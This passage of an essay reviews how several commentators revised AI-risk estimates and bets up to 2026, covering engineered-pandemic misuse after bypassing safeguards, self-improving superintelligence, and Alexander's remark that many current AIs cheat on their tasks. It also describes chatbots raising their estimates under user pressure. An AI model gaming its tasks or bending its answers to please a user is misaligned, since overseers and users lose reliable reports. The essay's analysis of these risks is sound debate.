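Smith next considered how AI could cause starvation. Farm machinery runs on software, and AI will soon write most of it. If that software failed ten years from now, there might not be enough human programmers left to repair it. Smith cited an Anthropic trial in which developers who had used AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had just done. But he thought people could probably get another company's AI to fix the damage, which is close to Hanson's argument that competition between AIs will protect us.

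Smith's greatest fear was that a malicious person would bypass an AI's safeguards and use it to create an engineered pandemic. Competition gives less protection here, since one obedient AI in the wrong hands might be enough. Smith cited a test of practical problem-solving in virology on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while specialists averaged 22.1% in their own areas. He admitted he was no expert in biology. The test also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do, and when Smith asked GPT-5.2 about the danger, its answer was that a catastrophe of this kind was unlikely but not negligible, and extinction less likely still.

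### How large was Smith's change?

In an interview with Shapira soon afterwards, Smith put the risk at about 10% and agreed that this was ten times his earlier figure. His 0.1% from December covered only extinction, while the new 10% also covers the collapse of civilisation, which he said he would "maybe" have put at 1% earlier. So the tenfold rise is mainly in the risk of collapse. He expected survivors but didn't know whether they could rebuild. Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse that humanity never recovers from, but Smith said he had no useful number for that.

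His account of his earlier estimate also wavered. When Shapira asked what he would have said a year before, he replied "probably about ten percent", which would mean he hadn't changed his mind. He then explained that he would have reached 10% if somebody had described today's agents to him, so his actual estimate at the time could have been much lower.

The 10% estimate is weakly supported. Smith questioned several AI models, whose estimates began at 1.5%, and kept pressing them until the estimates reached 10% and stopped rising. Answers that chatbots raise under pressure from a user don't provide independent support for the figure. He also looked at a 2023 survey of forecasters, whose answers clustered near zero and near 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group was right.

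Smith changed his mind because AI agents became more capable and worked alone for longer while still doing what people told them. He had expected AIs to start wandering off task or pursuing their own aims before they became very powerful, which would have warned people and led them to restrict agents. He now expects AI to go from chatbot to genie to god, and he fears the genie most because it will do what anyone asks.

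Smith therefore lowers his estimate when an AI agent goes rogue, because a disobedient agent is less useful to a murderer and a small accident frightens society into taking precautions. He observed that people didn't worry enough about nuclear terrorism until the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though those attacks weren't nuclear. The swarm of OpenAI agents that helped turn Amodei towards a slowdown fits Smith's point about precautions, but it is also evidence against his belief that powerful agents will stay obedient.

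Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit, since people like him had seen progress towards agents in 2023. Smith said no, and he thought even less of Yudkowsky's side than before because its talk of superintelligence had made it harder to warn politicians about anything else. He said people in Washington began conversations by checking that he wasn't "with the Yudkowsky people". Shapira replied that some people there do support Yudkowsky's institute.

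That is a complaint about tactics, and Yudkowsky could have forecast well even if he lobbied badly. In Smith's scenario for 2026, agents set up a company and deal with a laboratory that may not know what it is making. Smith had called much the same steps impossible for LLMs in 2023. The main difference is that a human now gives the order. Yudkowsky's side was therefore right about what such systems would be able to do, though Smith still disagrees about what goals they will have.

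Smith said that a couple of years earlier he would have called people about as scared as they should be, but that he now thought they weren't scared enough. He believed a 10% risk justified drastic action, but said that choosing a policy, including whether to pause, was beyond him. He thought policy should go in much the same direction whether the risk was his 10% or Shapira's 50%.

### Caplan's exam bet

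Caplan changed his mind faster, and about something much narrower. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) reported in January that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver, and thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed, and they bet $500. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if it earns an A on at least five. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or a grade was unfair.

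OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Barnett (2023), in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, tried to mark as strictly as Caplan and found that the model passed the threshold for an A, though not by a huge margin. Caplan (2023), in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, then marked a separate attempt himself and gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote.

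He refused to concede, though, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. If q is the chance of an A on any one exam, and the six results are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is

6q⁵(1 − q) + q⁶

Before GPT-4, Caplan wouldn't have been surprised by an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each exam, Barnett wins the bet only 11% of the time. For Caplan's chance of winning to fall to 10–15%, the AI's chance of an A on each exam has to be about 90%. GPT-4 had therefore roughly reversed the odds within three months.

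GPT-4 might have seen the exam and model answers that Caplan had posted online, so he tested it on an exam from a new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) reported that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. He called it "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who believed in the resurrection only after touching the wounds.

Caplan's bet does not seem to have been formally settled. He had won every bet he made for nearly two decades, but he said in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that he expected to lose this one. His chance of winning was later 7% on a prediction market listed alongside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

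Caplan called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule that new technologies disappoint. One exception is no reason to abandon a rule that holds 95% of the time. But a reader had already identified the problem with using it to judge AI. Someone who always predicts disappointment will usually be right, but will miss every technology that transforms the world until the change is obvious.

Caplan has kept the rule for larger questions. In his later bet with Karnofsky, he still expected AI to need decades to "work its ultimate magic". When he announced his 2026 bet with Colbourn, he granted that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people had expected, but he answered the prospect of extinction with "Bah!" He added that anyone who feared AI in 2017 should think his defeat even more foreseeable now.

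An exam result can't settle that disagreement, because learning whether an AI can explain supply and demand needn't change anyone's view of what AIs will want or whether people can control them. Caplan could reasonably keep his view of extinction after GPT-4, but he could no longer support it by saying that AI usually disappoints.

### What Cowen and Hanson kept

Cowen has also raised his view of AI's abilities. Aschenbrenner recalled that in 2022 Cowen didn't know whether advanced AI could come soon. In April 2025, on the day OpenAI released o3, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he thought the model was AGI. He added that its arrival would not change society much by itself, because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

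Cowen judged o3 to be AGI by asking it questions and seeing how intelligent the answers were. Someone who defines AGI as a machine that can do most office jobs might agree with everything else he said about o3 and still deny that it qualified. So his statement is good evidence that o3 impressed him, but it doesn't show how close he thinks AI is to the systems that Yudkowsky fears.

Cowen's view of the danger has hardly changed, and his 2026 posts on put options are as sceptical as his 2023 essay. This is consistent with his argument from radical uncertainty, because a more capable model gives little more reason to believe any specific long-run scenario. A drawback of the argument is that it is hard to say what he could learn from AI research that would make him more afraid. He has named one kind of evidence that would count, a fall in share prices, but share prices reflect what investors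 believe and only indirectly what AIs are like.

Hanson's most recent public estimate of the risk appears to be the figure below 1% that he gave Shapira in 2024, and nothing suggests that he has changed it. He is watching job automation and AI suppliers' revenue, so a model that passes exams or proves theorems needn't change his mind. His position could change within a few years if automation speeds up, but Yudkowsky would say that losing those years is too dangerous.

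### Yudkowsky's error and what he made of it

In September 2021, Yudkowsky exchanged written comments with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research. Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" during the 2010s than in the picture he had presented to Hanson.

He drew the pessimistic lesson that a foom might be more extreme than the cautious part of his forecast, as deep learning had already been. He was sure that an AI well above von Neumann's level, which could read its own code and experiment on copies of itself, could improve itself into a superintelligence. He was less sure how far below that level the process could begin, and warned Tallinn not to mistake his uncertainty for a limit on what might happen.

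Yudkowsky's mistake is a fair reason to expect powerful AI sooner. But he was also wrong about the route to it, which is more encouraging. The route companies took has given people years to study weaker systems, so there is reason to expect more practice before powerful AI arrives.

Yudkowsky suspected himself of a related bias. He wrote that his scenarios concentrated on endings he could predict, and that AI might start causing trouble earlier and more chaotically than he could foresee. But he doubted that such trouble would help, noting that Covid had by then killed 600,000 Americans and their institutions had changed very little. Smith disagrees. He expects small disasters to make people act, and events could show which of them is right.

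His policy has changed more than his forecast. He once wanted careful researchers to reach a takeoff first, but by 2023 he wanted every country to stop. He probably changed his mind because companies were making rapid progress with networks that nobody understood in detail, which left little time to invent an AI that could verify its own changes. No economist seems to have persuaded him.

Mowshowitz, who supported the pause letter in 2023 and Amodei's call for precautions in 2026, seems to have kept his position on policy.

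### Alexander's steady 20%

Alexander put the risk at 33% while arguing with Cowen in March 2023 and at 20% a year later. His estimate was still 20% in *My AI Opinions*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He didn't explain the earlier drop there, so its cause is partly a guess. In 2024 he had cited the good record of past inventions as one reason for a lower estimate, and Cowen's side had pressed similar arguments on him. This is the closest any of the bloggers came to changing an estimate because of an opponent's argument.

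The 2026 post also draws reasons for optimism from AI systems themselves. Language models seem surprisingly friendly and not prone to plotting. They also appear to know the full complexity of human values, which people once feared nobody could teach a machine. Experiments suggest that good and evil, as humans understand them, are such prominent directions inside a model that changing one part of its character can shift the rest the same way. But a model can know what people value without caring about it, and Alexander noted that many current AIs already cheat on their tasks.

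His 20% also depends on what companies do. If they pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives required, he would put the chance that the first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity at 50%. It doesn't cover every bad outcome either. If those AIs leave people alive, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a dictatorship or a war. Reading that as a conditional probability, the total is

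20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%

So Alexander could tell one person 20% and another 44% without contradicting himself.

He also gave a 40% chance that America and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI reaches the point of no return. He had arrived at a P(doom) of 20% before he considered a pause realistic, and calculated that he should perhaps lower it to 12%, which is 60% of 20%. He kept it at 20%, arguing that a pause would mostly postpone the danger and is more likely in worlds that were already going well. He also admitted that he might be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

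Alexander's policy position has shifted a little more than his forecast. In 2023 he argued for regulators who would hold up unsafe systems. By June 2026 he supported campaigning for a pause, "nervously but committedly", because he thought the issue had become prominent enough for more activism to help. He still preferred a monitored slowdown to a complete stop. He guessed that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance each of destroying itself with bioweapons, with nuclear weapons and through social decline. The combined risk is about 14%, not far below his figure for AI, but he still expected the pause to be worth it and called a five-year pause a "no-brainer".

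He said he hadn't changed his mind since *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress that he helped the AI Futures Project write. He had already expected slower progress than his co-authors, and now put the chance of an AI that could do 90% of office jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034.

### Arguments, bets and new systems

New AI systems caused the clearest changes of mind. GPT-4 convinced Caplan, o3 impressed Cowen, and coding agents alarmed Smith. Smith also discussed the danger with Charles Jones, who said he now expected the worst effects of AI to arrive before the best. But Smith described this as agreement with a conclusion he had already drawn from watching agents, so Jones's view reinforced the change more than it caused it.

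Bets mostly recorded changes of mind rather than causing them. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. Besiroglu did not concede until December. Barnett and Caplan both changed their minds before any deadline, because they could see which way the results were going. But bets help by making people write down in advance what would surprise them. Without one, Caplan could have decided after the fact that exams had never meant much.

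The same evidence can also lead two people to opposite conclusions. Smith became more worried because agents do what people tell them, while Alexander takes comfort from how friendly language models seem. Smith is mostly thinking about humans misusing AI, and Alexander about AI turning on humans. Alexander did consider Smith's engineered virus, but it worried him less. He expects companies to train their closed models heavily to refuse to help with such weapons, and governments to ban open models after the first serious scare. Smith doubts that laboratories around the world will keep humans in charge when full automation is cheaper.
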